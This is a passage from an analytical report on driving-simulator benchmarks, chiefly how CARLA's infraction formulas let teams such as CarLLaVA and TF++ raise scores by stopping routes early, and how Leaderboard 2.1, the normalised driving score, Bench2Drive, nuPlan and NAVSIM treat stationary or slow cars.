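These values are far below the 0.43 that the researchers estimated elsewhere in the paper, because they use reduced penalty factors (0.12 instead of 0.60 for a vehicle collision). The researchers state the reduction only for the normalised driving score, their proposed replacement for the driving score, but it appears to apply to the coefficients as well, since multiplying 0.07 by the route completion of 68.53 gives 4.8, close to the reported normalised score of 4.94. If vehicle collisions were the only infractions, a coefficient of 0.07 would mean 1.25 collisions per kilometre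 and 0.18 would mean 0.81. The agent therefore appears to have cut its collision rate by about a third by stopping early.

The improvement most likely comes from averaging over routes, because short runs without infractions pull up the mean. This probably also raised UniAD's score. The researchers do not say how they combined the routes, but the reported values are consistent with calculating one coefficient per route and averaging them. If TF++ hit other vehicles at random at a constant rate of 1.4 per kilometre, its mean rescaled coefficient would be 0.07 over drives of 8.5 km, the distance it covered without early stopping, and 0.21 over drives of 1.4 km. For the agent that had not seen Town13, a constant rate of 1.8 per kilometre gives 0.04 over the long drives and 0.15 over the short ones. Both calculated rises are slightly larger than the reported ones, so averaging alone could explain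 the whole improvement.

Other causes are possible. The first kilometre of the routes may be easier than the rest. One mistake may also lead to another, and a short run leaves less time for this to happen. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe TF++ pulling into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks, failing to return once the traffic cones were out of the camera's view, and then often colliding with oncoming traffic. The figures can be explained without either cause, though, and nobody can tell which causes contributed without results for individual routes.

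### CarLLaVA and TF++ stopped on purpose

The 2024 challenge had two tracks. Agents on the sensors track drove using cameras, laser scanners and similar equipment, while agents on the map track could also use a detailed road map. *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) lists LLM4AD, the team behind CarLLaVA, as champion of the sensors track with a score of 6.9. The Tübingen team behind TF++ came first on the map track and second on the sensors track. The table shows published results from the secret test routes.

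| Entry | Track | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Stopped on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarLLaVA | sensors | 6.87 | 18.08 | 0.42 | yes |
| CarLLaVA | map | 6.25 | 18.89 | 0.36 | yes |
| TF++ | map | 5.56 | 11.82 | 0.47 | yes |
| TF++ | sensors | 5.18 | 11.34 | 0.48 | yes |
| Kyber-E2E | map | 3.47 | 8.48 | 0.50 | unclear |
| CaRINA hybrid | sensors | 1.23 | 9.56 | 0.31 | unclear |
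| Older TF++, not retrained | sensors | 0.58 | 8.53 | 0.38 | unclear |

Zimmerlin and colleagues observed that no good entry in their comparison completed more than 18.1% of the distance, and concluded that all of them used early termination "either explicitly or implicitly". *SimLingo* lists a map-track result for CarLLaVA that is slightly above 18.1%, but this doesn't affect the argument. A more important caveat is that "implicitly" includes agents that broke down. Low route completion can't distinguish a planned stop from a failure, and some of the weakest entries covered about as much distance as Kyber-E2E, so the developers' own reports are better evidence of deliberate stopping.

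Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *CarLLaVA* that forcing the agent to stop a route early can maximise the driving score. Their agent tracked how far it had travelled and stopped after a set distance, but only once its steering angle was close to zero. This kept it from stopping in the middle of a junction, where other vehicles might have crashed into it.

The researchers could not calculate the ideal distance exactly, because the test routes and the number of hazards on them were secret. They used a rough formula for the expected score and then tried four distances on the official server.

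| CarLLaVA stops after | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

The choice of distance was worth more than some of the engineering. Moving the stop from 1.8 to 2.1 km raised the score by 2.4 points, whereas a new way of representing the car's planned path, one of the team's main technical contributions, raised it by 1.3. (Pretraining the image encoder on internet data mattered far more: without it, the score was 0.45.)

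Chance probably accounts for some of the difference between distances. CarLLaVA's infraction score and route completion imply a coefficient of about 0.63 and a best distance of about 2.1 km, which is the distance the team settled on. But the formula predicts similar scores for all four distances, between 6.9 and 7.7. When Renz and colleagues submitted the same agent repeatedly, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3 with a stop at 2.1 km and 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8 with a stop at 2.4 km. The means are 5.9 and 5.8, so there is no sign that either distance was better. The researchers did not report repeat runs for the two shorter distances, whose scores are further from the formula's predictions. Hazards may have been unusually dense near the start of the test routes, in which case an agent that stopped at 1.3 km would incur most of the penalties but cover little of the distance.

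Variation between submissions also makes the winning margin less impressive. CarLLaVA beat TF++ by 1.7 points on the sensors track with its first submission at 2.1 km, but its mean over three submissions was only 0.7 points above TF++'s single score. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that identical submissions of their own agent also differed by more than a point.

TF++'s method was simpler than CarLLaVA's. Once the car had covered 1.5 km, as measured with its speed sensor, the software set the target speed to zero, and the car stood still until the server closed the route. Judging by their route completion on test routes of average length, CarLLaVA drove about 1.9 km on average and TF++ about 1.2 km, both a little short of their planned stops. Some runs must have ended earlier for other reasons, and Zimmerlin and colleagues mention technical problems that kept TF++ from starting on some routes.

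The two teams may not have found the strategy independently. Renz was affiliated with both Tübingen and the driving company Wayve, and the CarLLaVA report thanks all five TF++ researchers for discussions and help with the expert.

### Kyber-E2E and the benefit of breaking down

Kyber-E2E, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, won the map track of the 2023 challenge with a driving score of 3.11. It completed only 5.3% of the distance and had an infraction score of 0.67. Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, attribute its halts to errors in perception. In harsh weather, for example, the software sometimes mistook green traffic lights for red and waited indefinitely. It also could not see far enough ahead to judge whether it was safe to pull into the oncoming lane around an obstacle. The paper does not describe a rule for stopping after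 a chosen distance.

In their tests, they accidentally ran a version of the TF++ experiment. They removed a module that used the road map to correct errors in the detected objects and traffic signs, and the driving score rose, though they had expected it to fall.

| Kyber-E2E on the Town13 validation routes | Complete system | Correction module removed |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 39.01 | 8.59 |
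| Infraction score | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Driving score | 1.99 | 2.45 |
| Collisions per route | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Red lights run per route | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Routes on which the agent got blocked | 94% | 100% |

Without the module, the agent often reacted to things that were not there and got stuck. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the shorter drives, on which the agent committed fewer infractions.

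The damaged system drove somewhat worse per kilometre. On routes of 12.39 km, both versions had about 1.2 collisions per kilometre, but the damaged one ran red lights three times as often. Weighting the scored infractions by the official factors gives infraction coefficients of about 0.45 for the complete system and 0.37 for the damaged one. Removing a useful component made the agent drive worse and score higher, although nobody intended it to stop. The 0.46-point gain is small enough to be partly due to chance, but exposure clearly fell.

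It is less clear what happened on the secret test routes. The complete system covered 39% of the distance in Zhang and colleagues' own tests but 5.3% in the 2023 competition, and they do not explain the difference. Either a hidden distance limit or software failures on the server would produce such a gap. The leaderboard shows no blocked events for the later result in the table of entries, which has a driving score of 3.47. CarLLaVA was blocked about 0.45 times per kilometre and TF++ about 0.73 times, as expected of cars that stop and wait for the server to close the route. Kyber-E2E's runs apparently ended for some reason other than standing still, such as a lost connection, a software error or leaving the route.

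*Kyber-E2E submission to CVPR's CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge*, by Elmahgiubi, Arasteh and colleagues, describes a revised system for 2024 with separately trained perception and planning modules. *SimLingo* lists a score of 5.47 for Kyber-E2E, with a route completion of 15.89 and an infraction score of 0.34. This score was higher than the 3.47 result because the agent drove almost twice as far. The agent may have become more reliable, or its developers may have moved its stopping point, so the increase does not show whether any of the stops were deliberate.

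### The organisers' account

CARLA's organisers said they changed the formula in Leaderboard 2.1 because of early stopping. They blamed the exponential form of the infraction score, under which an agent risked more by moving than by staying still. They said early-stopping strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard", because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish the route and improve their software.

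The organisers did not say how many teams had stopped early or name any. Two of the roughly 40 teams that entered the 2024 challenge described their stopping rules in their challenge reports, CarLLaVA and TF++, and those two teams took the top places. The official announcement of the winners still did not mention early stopping, and it gave LLM4AD an additional award for its innovative use of language models.

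CARLA's explanation is correct but incomplete, because multiplied penalties reward stopping early only when infractions are frequent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* identifies both conditions, the multiplied penalties and the frequent infractions. An agent with fewer than about two vehicle collisions on a typical test route would have had no reason to stop early under the old formula, but no entry on Leaderboard 2.0 drove nearly that well.

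## Did the 2025 change to the CARLA formula remove the reward for stopping?

Under CARLA's new formula, an agent whose infractions are spread fairly evenly no longer gains by stopping every route after a fixed distance. An agent can still gain by stopping just before a stretch it finds hard, especially if it has driven cleanly up to that point. The normalised driving score, which Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, has different weaknesses.

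### The normalised driving score

The normalised driving score (NDS) is route completion multiplied by the infraction coefficient instead of the infraction score. For an agent that drives a fraction $x$ of the route,

$$NDS(x) = RC \times I \approx 100\,x\,I$$

If an agent commits infractions at a steady rate, its infraction coefficient $I$ stays the same however far it drives, so its score rises in proportion to distance. An agent with one vehicle collision per kilometre has a coefficient of 0.60. Its normalised score is 30 halfway along the route and 60 at the end.

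Zimmerlin and colleagues applied the new normalised score to TF++ with and without its stopping rule. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024) gives the same comparison for the earlier test. In all three cases, the original driving score was at least three times as high for stopping as for driving on, but the normalised score is higher for driving on.

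| Agent | NDS, driving on | NDS, stopping early | Ratio | Ratio of distances driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, all towns | 4.94 | 2.27 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| TF++, without Town13 | 2.12 | 1.30 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| TF++, earlier test | 5.02 | 0.98 | 5.1 | 8.8 |

The last two columns differ, so the coefficient still depends on distance. The stopping agents lose much less than they should, probably because averaging one coefficient per route favors short runs.

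For a bad enough driver, this brings back the reward for stopping. Suppose an agent hits other vehicles at random, three times per kilometre, on the 12.39 km validation routes. If it finishes every route, its expected normalised score is 0.3. If it stops after 330 metres, its expected score is 1.0, because it has a 37% chance of stopping before its first collision and getting a perfect coefficient of 1. With the reduced penalty factors that Zimmerlin and colleagues used, stopping early raises the expected score of any agent with more than about 2.2 collisions per kilometre. TF++ is not far below that threshold, at an estimated 1.4 to 1.8, and UniAD is far above it. With the official factors, the threshold would be about 12. An evaluator could avoid the problem by adding up infractions and kilometres over all routes before calculating the coefficient.

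The normalised score also penalises single infractions lightly on long routes. An agent that hits one pedestrian on an otherwise clean 10.295 km route loses 6.5 points with the official factor and 20 with the reduced one, compared with 50 under either CARLA formula. On a 150-metre route, however, the penalty is severe, because one vehicle collision amounts to 6.7 per kilometre and cuts the coefficient to 0.03. Normalised scores from routes of different lengths are therefore not comparable. *PlanT 2.0* reports the normalised score only for the long validation routes and keeps the official driving score for shorter ones.

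### What CARLA changed

Leaderboard 2.1 still multiplies route completion by an infraction score, but CARLA now calculates that score as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of kind $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. A larger weight means a heavier penalty, whereas in version 2.0 a smaller factor did. The table shows what remains of a perfect score after one infraction of each kind.

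| Infraction | Weight in 2.1 | Score after one, 2.1 | Score after one, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
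| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.40 | down to 0.71 | down to 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first infraction lowers the infraction score by almost the same amount as before, but repeated infractions lower it less. After five vehicle collisions, the score is 0.08 under the old formula and 0.22 under the new one. After ten, it is 0.006 under the old formula and 0.125 under the new one.

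CARLA called the new infraction score linear and said that early stopping "will no longer be valid". Strictly, only the denominator is linear. The score itself falls along a curve that flattens with each infraction, which weakens the incentive to stop. The routes and scenarios stayed the same, so anyone who knows a recorded run's infraction counts can score it under both formulas.

### Driving on at a steady infraction rate

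Let $w$ be the agent's weighted infractions per kilometre, so that one vehicle collision per kilometre gives $w = 0.7$. After $d$ kilometres of a route of length $L$, the driving score and its slope are

$$DS(d) = \frac{100\,d/L}{1 + wd}, \qquad \frac{d\,DS}{dd} = \frac{100}{L\,(1+wd)^2}$$

The slope is always positive, so driving another kilometre always raises the score. But the slope shrinks quickly as $wd$ grows, and the score can never exceed $100/(Lw)$. The table gives the scores for one vehicle collision per kilometre on a route of 10.295 km, the average length of the secret test routes.

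| Agent stops after | Driving score, 2.0 | Driving score, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 1.96 km (best under 2.0) | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 km | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| 8 km | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| 10.295 km (finish) | 0.5 | 12.2 |

Under the old formula this agent lost more than nine tenths of its best score by finishing. Now it gains about half as much again. The conclusion holds if collisions happen at random instead of exactly once per kilometre: the expected scores are then 9.6 for stopping at 1.96 km and 13.3 for finishing. (With random infractions, the expected score is certain to rise with distance only if no weight exceeds 1. CARLA's largest weight is exactly 1.)

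The new formula also ranks agents more sensibly. Under the old one, an agent that had one collision per kilometre and finished its routes scored 0.5, below TF++, which had 1.65 collisions per kilometre but scored about 4 by stopping early. Under the 2.1 formula, the first agent scores 12.2 by finishing, while TF++ could expect no more than 7.8 wherever it stopped. Driving better also now raises the score more than choosing a good stopping point does. Halving the first agent's collisions would raise its score for the whole route from 12.2 to 21.7.

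The incentive to finish is weak for agents that drive poorly, though. The agent in the table earns half its final score in the first 1.1 km and only 1.3 points in the second half of the route. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* describes the revision as a strong incentive to complete the route, which is true for agents with few infractions. But for an agent that collides every kilometre, the last few kilometres add less to the score than the ordinary variation between two submissions.

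CARLA still reports the infraction score separately, and an agent can still improve it by stopping early. In this example, the score is 0.42 if the agent stops at 1.96 km and 0.12 if it finishes the route. Under either version of the formula, a reader who compares agents by infraction score alone will mistake stopping early for safer driving.

### Stopping before a hard stretch

An agent has driven 90% of a route without an infraction. If it stops, it scores 90. If it continues, it has some probability $p$ of hitting another vehicle before the end, and after the collision it can still finish. Its expected scores are

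$$\text{2.0: } 100 - 40p, \qquad \text{2.1: } 100 - 41.2p$$

Stopping scores better when $p$ is above 25% under the old formula and above 24% under the new one. The threshold barely moved because only the first infraction matters in this case, and the revision hardly changed its penalty.

Version 2.1 did change the effect of earlier infractions. Under 2.0, an agent 90% of the way along a route has a higher expected score if it stops whenever its risk of a collision on the rest of the route is above 25%. This threshold is the same whatever has happened before, since a collision always removes 40% of the remaining score. Under 2.1, it rises to 34% if the agent has already hit one vehicle and to 44% if it has hit two. After eight, the agent scores higher by continuing even if it is certain to have one more collision. The reward for stopping has therefore moved from the worst drivers to the best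 ones. An agent that averages one collision per kilometre will almost never get 90% of the way without an infraction (the odds are about 1 in 10,000), but clean runs of that length will become common as agents improve.

The normalised score does better on this example. With the official penalty factors, a collision would take 4.8 points off the agent's score, less than the 10 points it would earn for the rest of the route, so stopping never raises its expected score. With the reduced factors, stopping raises the expected score if the chance of a collision is above 54%. The drawback of the normalised score is its leniency towards serious single infractions.

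The same problem arises on longer stretches if the hazards are uneven. Comparing a stop after $d$ kilometres with finishing the route, and using average infraction counts, finishing gives the higher 2.1 score if

$$w_{\text{ahead}} < w_{\text{behind}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

where the two rates are the weighted infractions per kilometre on the road ahead and on the road already driven. At a steady rate the two are equal and the condition always holds. It fails when the road ahead is clearly harder, and the margin $1/d$ shrinks as the agent drives.

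In the earlier example, an agent on a 10 km route has 0.1 vehicle collisions per kilometre for the first 8 km and 2 per kilometre for the last 2 km. At 8 km, the weighted rate is 1.4 ahead and 0.07 behind, and $1/d$ is 0.125, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Stopping there gives a driving score of 51 and finishing gives 23, compared with 53 and 9 under the old formula. The revision reduced the advantage of stopping from about sixfold to about twofold, but did not remove it.

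Exploiting this is harder than what CarLLaVA and TF++ did in 2024, which required only a distance counter. Hard stretches come at different points on different routes, so a fixed distance will miss most of them, and the agent would have to recognise a dangerous situation before entering it. VLAAD, a module from the collision-aware study, could do this crudely. It estimates the risk of a collision from the last few seconds of video, and the driving software uses the estimate to drive more carefully. A competitor could use such an estimate to decide when to quit. It would often be wrong, since on simulated clips the best version ranks a collision clip above a normal one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

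### Does a halted car escape the slow-driving penalty?

Under the written rules, the 2025 change removed the reward for stopping. But CARLA still applies the penalty only when the agent completes each quarter of the route. On an average test route, the first check comes at about 2.6 km, and TF++ stopped after 1.5 km. A car that stops at 90% of the route has passed three checks and avoids the fourth.

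Nothing else in the 2.1 rules removes the reward for stopping, because the time limits are unchanged and being blocked still has no weight. The normalised score doesn't remove it either, because Zimmerlin left slow driving out of the coefficient, reasoning that it has no constant factor and hardly affects the result.

The penalty can even create a small reward for stopping. Suppose an agent drives so slowly that it gets the full weight of 0.4 at every check, but commits no other infraction. If it finishes, it receives four penalties and scores $100/2.6$, or about 38, whereas if it halts just before the finish, it receives three and scores about 45. This would be rare, since an agent can avoid the penalty without driving fast. The expert PDM-Lite aims for 72% of the speed limit on a free road, which Zimmerlin found was enough.

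### Results under the normalised score

Few researchers have published normalised scores, and most of those who have are from Tübingen, where the measure originated. *PlanT 2.0* tested a planner of the same name that, like the expert, gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested TFv6, a successor to TF++ that drives from sensors. All the results below are from the Town13 validation routes.

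| Agent | Trained on Town13 | Route completion | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | 1.42 | 0.00 |
| TF++ | yes | 68.53 | 4.94 |
| TFv6 | yes | 71.82 | 14.65 |
| PlanT 2.0 | yes | 90.6 | 28.6 |
| TF++ | no | 50.20 | 2.12 |
| TFv6 | no | 39.70 | 4.04 |
| PlanT 2.0 | no | 83.4 | 13.4 |
| PDM-Lite (rule-based expert) | – | 92.35 | 61.55 |

The planner covers nearly as much distance as the expert but gets less than half its score, so the gap must come from infractions. Dividing each score by route completion gives coefficients of about 0.32 and 0.67. If both evaluations used the reduced factors, these are equivalent to roughly 0.5 vehicle collisions per kilometre for the planner and 0.2 for the expert. Here the normalised score does what its inventors intended: it separates two agents that drive about equally far by how cleanly they drive. (Nguyen and colleagues list a lower result for the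 expert, 58.50 at a route completion of 83.40, so even the reference point is uncertain by a few points.)

TFv6 is harder to judge. When neither agent had trained on Town13, TFv6 scored almost twice as much as TF++ but drove a fifth less. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it drives more safely, citing its higher infraction score and coefficient. But its mean coefficient (0.22) times its route completion (39.70) is 8.7, more than double its actual score of 4.04, so its best coefficients came from its shortest runs. On another benchmark, the changes that led to TFv6 made the agent leave the route more often, because it no longer steered so hard towards the next route point. Leaving the route ends a run without a penalty, and TFv6 may have left the route more often in Town13 too. The comparison between the agents trained on all towns supports their conclusion much better. There, TFv6 drove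 slightly further than TF++, its coefficient was 0.20 against 0.07, and the product of its two means (14.4) nearly equals its score.

### Results under Leaderboard 2.1

The collision-aware study, from March 2026, used the new formula on the same validation routes and also reported the distance driven and the collision rate. It further trained released versions of TF++ with and without VLAAD's risk estimate. The version marked MIL uses a training method that concentrates the estimate on the moments around a collision.

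| Agent | Distance driven (km) | Collisions per km | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 97.94 | 1.647 | 39.29 | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| Further training only | 97.11 | 1.730 | 38.61 | 0.183 | 4.380 |
| With VLAAD | 89.86 | 1.871 | 36.18 | 0.187 | 4.440 |
| With VLAAD-MIL | 104.29 | 1.609 | 41.89 | 0.217 | 5.069 |
| With VLAAD-MIL, trained from scratch | 111.50 | 1.583 | 46.41 | 0.199 | 4.881 |

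The extra columns are useful because they show declines that don't appear in the driving score. The agent with plain VLAAD drove 8% less than TF++ and had 14% more collisions per kilometre, yet their driving scores are nearly identical.

The agent trained from scratch drove furthest and had the lowest collision rate, but its infraction score was lower than the other VLAAD-MIL agent's (0.199 versus 0.217). The researchers attribute this to infractions other than collisions. Distance also contributed, because at the same infraction rate, driving 7% further would lower the score from 0.217 to about 0.206, more than half of the drop. Driving further would not lower the driving score under the new formula, though, so the researchers' explanation is probably right for at least part of the difference. The two agents' driving scores differ by only 0.19 points, which may be chance. The improvement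 of VLAAD-MIL over TF++ is better supported. The researchers averaged three runs on each of the 20 routes, compared the two route by route, and found a mean gain of 0.63 points (p = 0.016).

None of these agents had a stopping rule, so the study doesn't directly test whether stopping early still raises the score. A calculation suggests that it would not lower TF++'s score much. At 1.647 vehicle collisions per kilometre, the 2.1 formula gives a driving score of 4.4 to an agent that stops every validation route after 1.5 km, or 5.3 if the calculation allows for chance. TF++ scored 4.44 without a stopping rule. An agent that finished every route at the same collision rate would score 6.5 under the formula, but TF++ covered only 39% of the distance, so it could not get the full benefit of finishing. These figures assume evenly spread collisions and no other infractions, so they don't prove that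 a stopping rule would help, but they make it doubtful that the new formula noticeably penalizes one at this level of driving.

No team could check this on the secret routes when the study came out, because CARLA's test server was inactive. The study's results can therefore be compared with other runs on the public validation routes, but not with the 2024 competition.

Researchers have also not yet settled on one formula. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic situations, adopted the 2.1 formula and its weights. *SafeDrive* (2026) still multiplies the old factors to score its agent on Bench2Drive, and Nguyen and colleagues also follow the 2.0 rules, adding the normalised score only for Town13. The choice makes little difference on Bench2Drive's short routes, since most runs have at most one or two infractions and the two formulas penalise the first almost equally. On 12 km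 routes, a driving score can't be interpreted without its formula, because ten vehicle collisions on a completed route give 0.6 under the 2.0 formula and 12.5 under the 2.1 formula.

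## How do other driving benchmarks penalise an agent that stands still?

On most driving benchmarks, a car that never moves scores zero. Bench2Drive, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) and *DriveArena* (2024) all multiply their other terms by the share of the route covered. nuPlan, which simulates traffic from recordings of real driving, gives a score of zero if the car makes too little progress. NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans on similar recordings, averages progress with other terms, so a motionless car can still score more than half the maximum.

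The benchmarks' scores differ more for a car that stops halfway than for one that never moves. The table gives scores for both cases on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the published formulas assuming a clear road ahead and no infractions.

| Measure | Car never moves | Car stops cleanly halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 0 | 50 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 0 | 0 |
| nuPlan | 0 | 84 |
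| NAVSIM, version 1 | up to 58 | up to 79 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | up to 69 | up to 84 |
| DriveHierarchy | 0 | up to 35 |
| DriveArena | 0 | up to 50 |

### Short routes and the success rate

Bench2Drive has five routes of about 150 metres for each of 44 staged situations. *Bench2Drive* explains that the routes are short so that each result reflects a single skill and fewer penalties are multiplied together. It also argues that the heavy penalties in the driving score encourage over-cautious driving. On one of these routes, though, a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, while a car that hits another vehicle and then finishes scores 60.

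Partial credit can give an agent a driving score above zero even when it fails every route. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 18.05 and a success rate of 0% for AD-MLP, a small neural network that plans from the car's own recent motion, with no cameras or other view of the road. A car would get about the same driving score by covering 27 metres of each 150-metre route without an infraction, or by finishing every route with three or four vehicle collisions.

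A parked car gets a driving score of zero, but a car that never brakes can score almost as high as two well-known driving systems. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next route point. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 48.57 and finished two routes without a counted infraction. The camera-based networks UniAD and VAD scored 53.42 and 52.37 on the same routes, and each finished three without a counted infraction.

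Some of UniAD's score also came from the test software. Bench2Drive's default controller can replace an agent's steering with an angle towards the route point. When the researchers switched this off, UniAD's driving score fell to 19.76 and its success rate to zero, while VAD's driving score hardly changed.

The success rate gives no partial credit, but it also ignores the severity of failures. A car that never leaves the start and a car that runs over a pedestrian each count as one failed route. An agent can also become much safer without any change in its success rate if it still commits a minor infraction on each route it used to fail.

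*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* argues that short routes do not adequately test long-term planning. UniAD has a driving score of 45.81 on the full set of Bench2Drive routes, but it covered almost none of the long Town13 routes.

### Two ways to score slow driving

Bench2Drive driving scores come from two protocols. The first keeps CARLA Leaderboard 2.0's penalty for slow driving. The second, Bench2Drive's own, leaves slow driving out of both the driving score and the success rate, reports speed separately as "efficiency", and allows more time per route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) cites the agent Hydra-NeXt, which scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

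Other agents are affected far more. The table combines the scores that Wang and colleagues list under the CARLA protocol with later results under Bench2Drive's own protocol. AD-MLP's lower score comes from an early version of the Bench2Drive paper, and the other results in that version match the CARLA-protocol list. An efficiency of 100 means the car kept pace with surrounding traffic.

| Agent | Driving score, CARLA protocol | Driving score, Bench2Drive protocol | Increase | Efficiency |
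|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 7% | 158 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 12% | 198 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 14% | 187 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 21% | 129 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 50% | 70 |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 57% | 69 |
| TCP | 23.63 | 40.70 | 72% | 54 |
| AD-MLP | 9.14 | 18.05 | 97% | 48 |

The four agents that drove slower than traffic gained at least 50%, and the four that drove faster gained at most 21%. The choice of protocol can therefore greatly change how two agents compare. For example, ThinkTwice and VAD are level under CARLA's rules but 20 points apart under Bench2Drive's. The longer time limit probably explains part of the increase, and some agents may have changed between tests.

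Neither protocol is clearly better. Under CARLA's factors, two full penalties for slow driving reduce the score to 49% of its value, about the same reduction as for hitting a pedestrian. An agent that slows down for a blind corner while the simulated traffic keeps its speed gets the same penalty as one that drives needlessly slowly on an empty road. Without the penalty, an agent can drive very slowly along every route without lowering its driving score, as long as it finishes in time.

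The separate efficiency figure doesn't reliably show that a car has stopped, either. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the car's speed relative to nearby traffic, averaged over 20 checkpoints along the route. A car that breaks down reaches no more checkpoints, so the time it spends stopped apparently isn't counted. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran UniAD and VAD on all 220 routes, they were stationary 46% and 48% of the time. The two agents still scored 135 and 153 for efficiency, which indicates speeds well above those of nearby traffic.

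### A comfort measure that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive also reports comfort, and a stationary car would get a perfect score on this measure. The evaluation program cuts each run into one-second pieces and counts a piece as comfortable if the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

Programming errors made this worse by causing the program to fail most pieces in which the car was moving. For example, it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made turns look 57 times as sharp. Across eight agents, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD had the two best comfort scores and the two worst driving scores. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly explains that TCP-ctrl, a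 version of TCP, had high comfort despite a low success rate because it accumulated comfortable pieces while making almost no progress.

Correcting the errors reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because stationary seconds still counted. When the researchers divided each route into 100 equal stretches instead of seconds and pooled the stretches from all routes, the correlation fell to 0.06. SparseDriveV2, which stood still only 7% of the time, rose from last place to fourth.

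This correction works like counting infractions per kilometre and has the same limitation. An agent that gets stuck before a difficult junction is never scored on how smoothly it drives through that junction. UniAD ranks second of the eight on the corrected measure, although it succeeded on only 11% of the routes.

### nuPlan's minimum progress

nuPlan runs last 15 seconds. The score is a weighted average multiplied by several gates, factors that are usually either 0 or 1. *CaRL* (2025) lists gates for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. It gives these weights for the average:

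$$\text{score} = \text{gates} \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

The time-to-collision term checks whether the car would soon hit something if it kept its present course. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, defines progress as the agent's distance along the route divided by that of the expert, the human driver in the recording. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), the progress gate sets the whole score to zero if this ratio is below 0.2, and the calculation treats any distance under 0.1 metres as 0.1 metres.

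nuPlan doesn't penalise an agent for standing still if the human driver also stood still. If the human covered 100 metres, a motionless agent has a progress ratio of 0.1/100, or 0.001, and scores zero. If the human spent the whole recording waiting at a red light, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and the agent can score 100.

The drawback of the gate is that the score jumps steeply at an arbitrary threshold. If the human drove 100 metres, an agent that drives 19 metres cleanly scores 0, and one that drives 20 metres scores 75, because progress makes up less than a third of the average. The remaining 80 metres add only 25 points. An at-fault collision with another vehicle reduces the whole score to 0, so an agent that has driven 20 metres has a higher expected score if it stops than if it continues with a collision risk above 25%.

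Competent planners seldom fail the gate. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. In traffic that reacts to the car, the share of runs that passed the gate rose from 96.0% to 99.6%, and average progress rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Peak jerk also increased, so the driving became somewhat rougher.

The threshold matters more when researchers build other measures on it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports a success rate that counts any run scoring above zero as a success. A car that stops after a fifth of the human's distance would therefore succeed there but fail on Bench2Drive. *nuPlan-R* also reports how often an agent scores above 0.5 on every core measure, including efficiency. This is a stricter test of progress, but it uses another arbitrary threshold.

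### How NAVSIM weighs progress

*NAVSIM* (2024) gives the agent real camera images and asks once for a four-second plan. It then simulates the plan without letting other road users react. Version 1 multiplies two gates, for at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area, by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \text{gates} \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{12}$$

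NAVSIM measures progress relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, and no gate depends on it. A car that stays parked can score 7/12, or 58%. Collisions are unlikely to lower that score, because NAVSIM doesn't blame a stationary car for certain crashes. If the car is already moving when the plan begins, it has to brake, which earns a little progress but may fail the comfort test.

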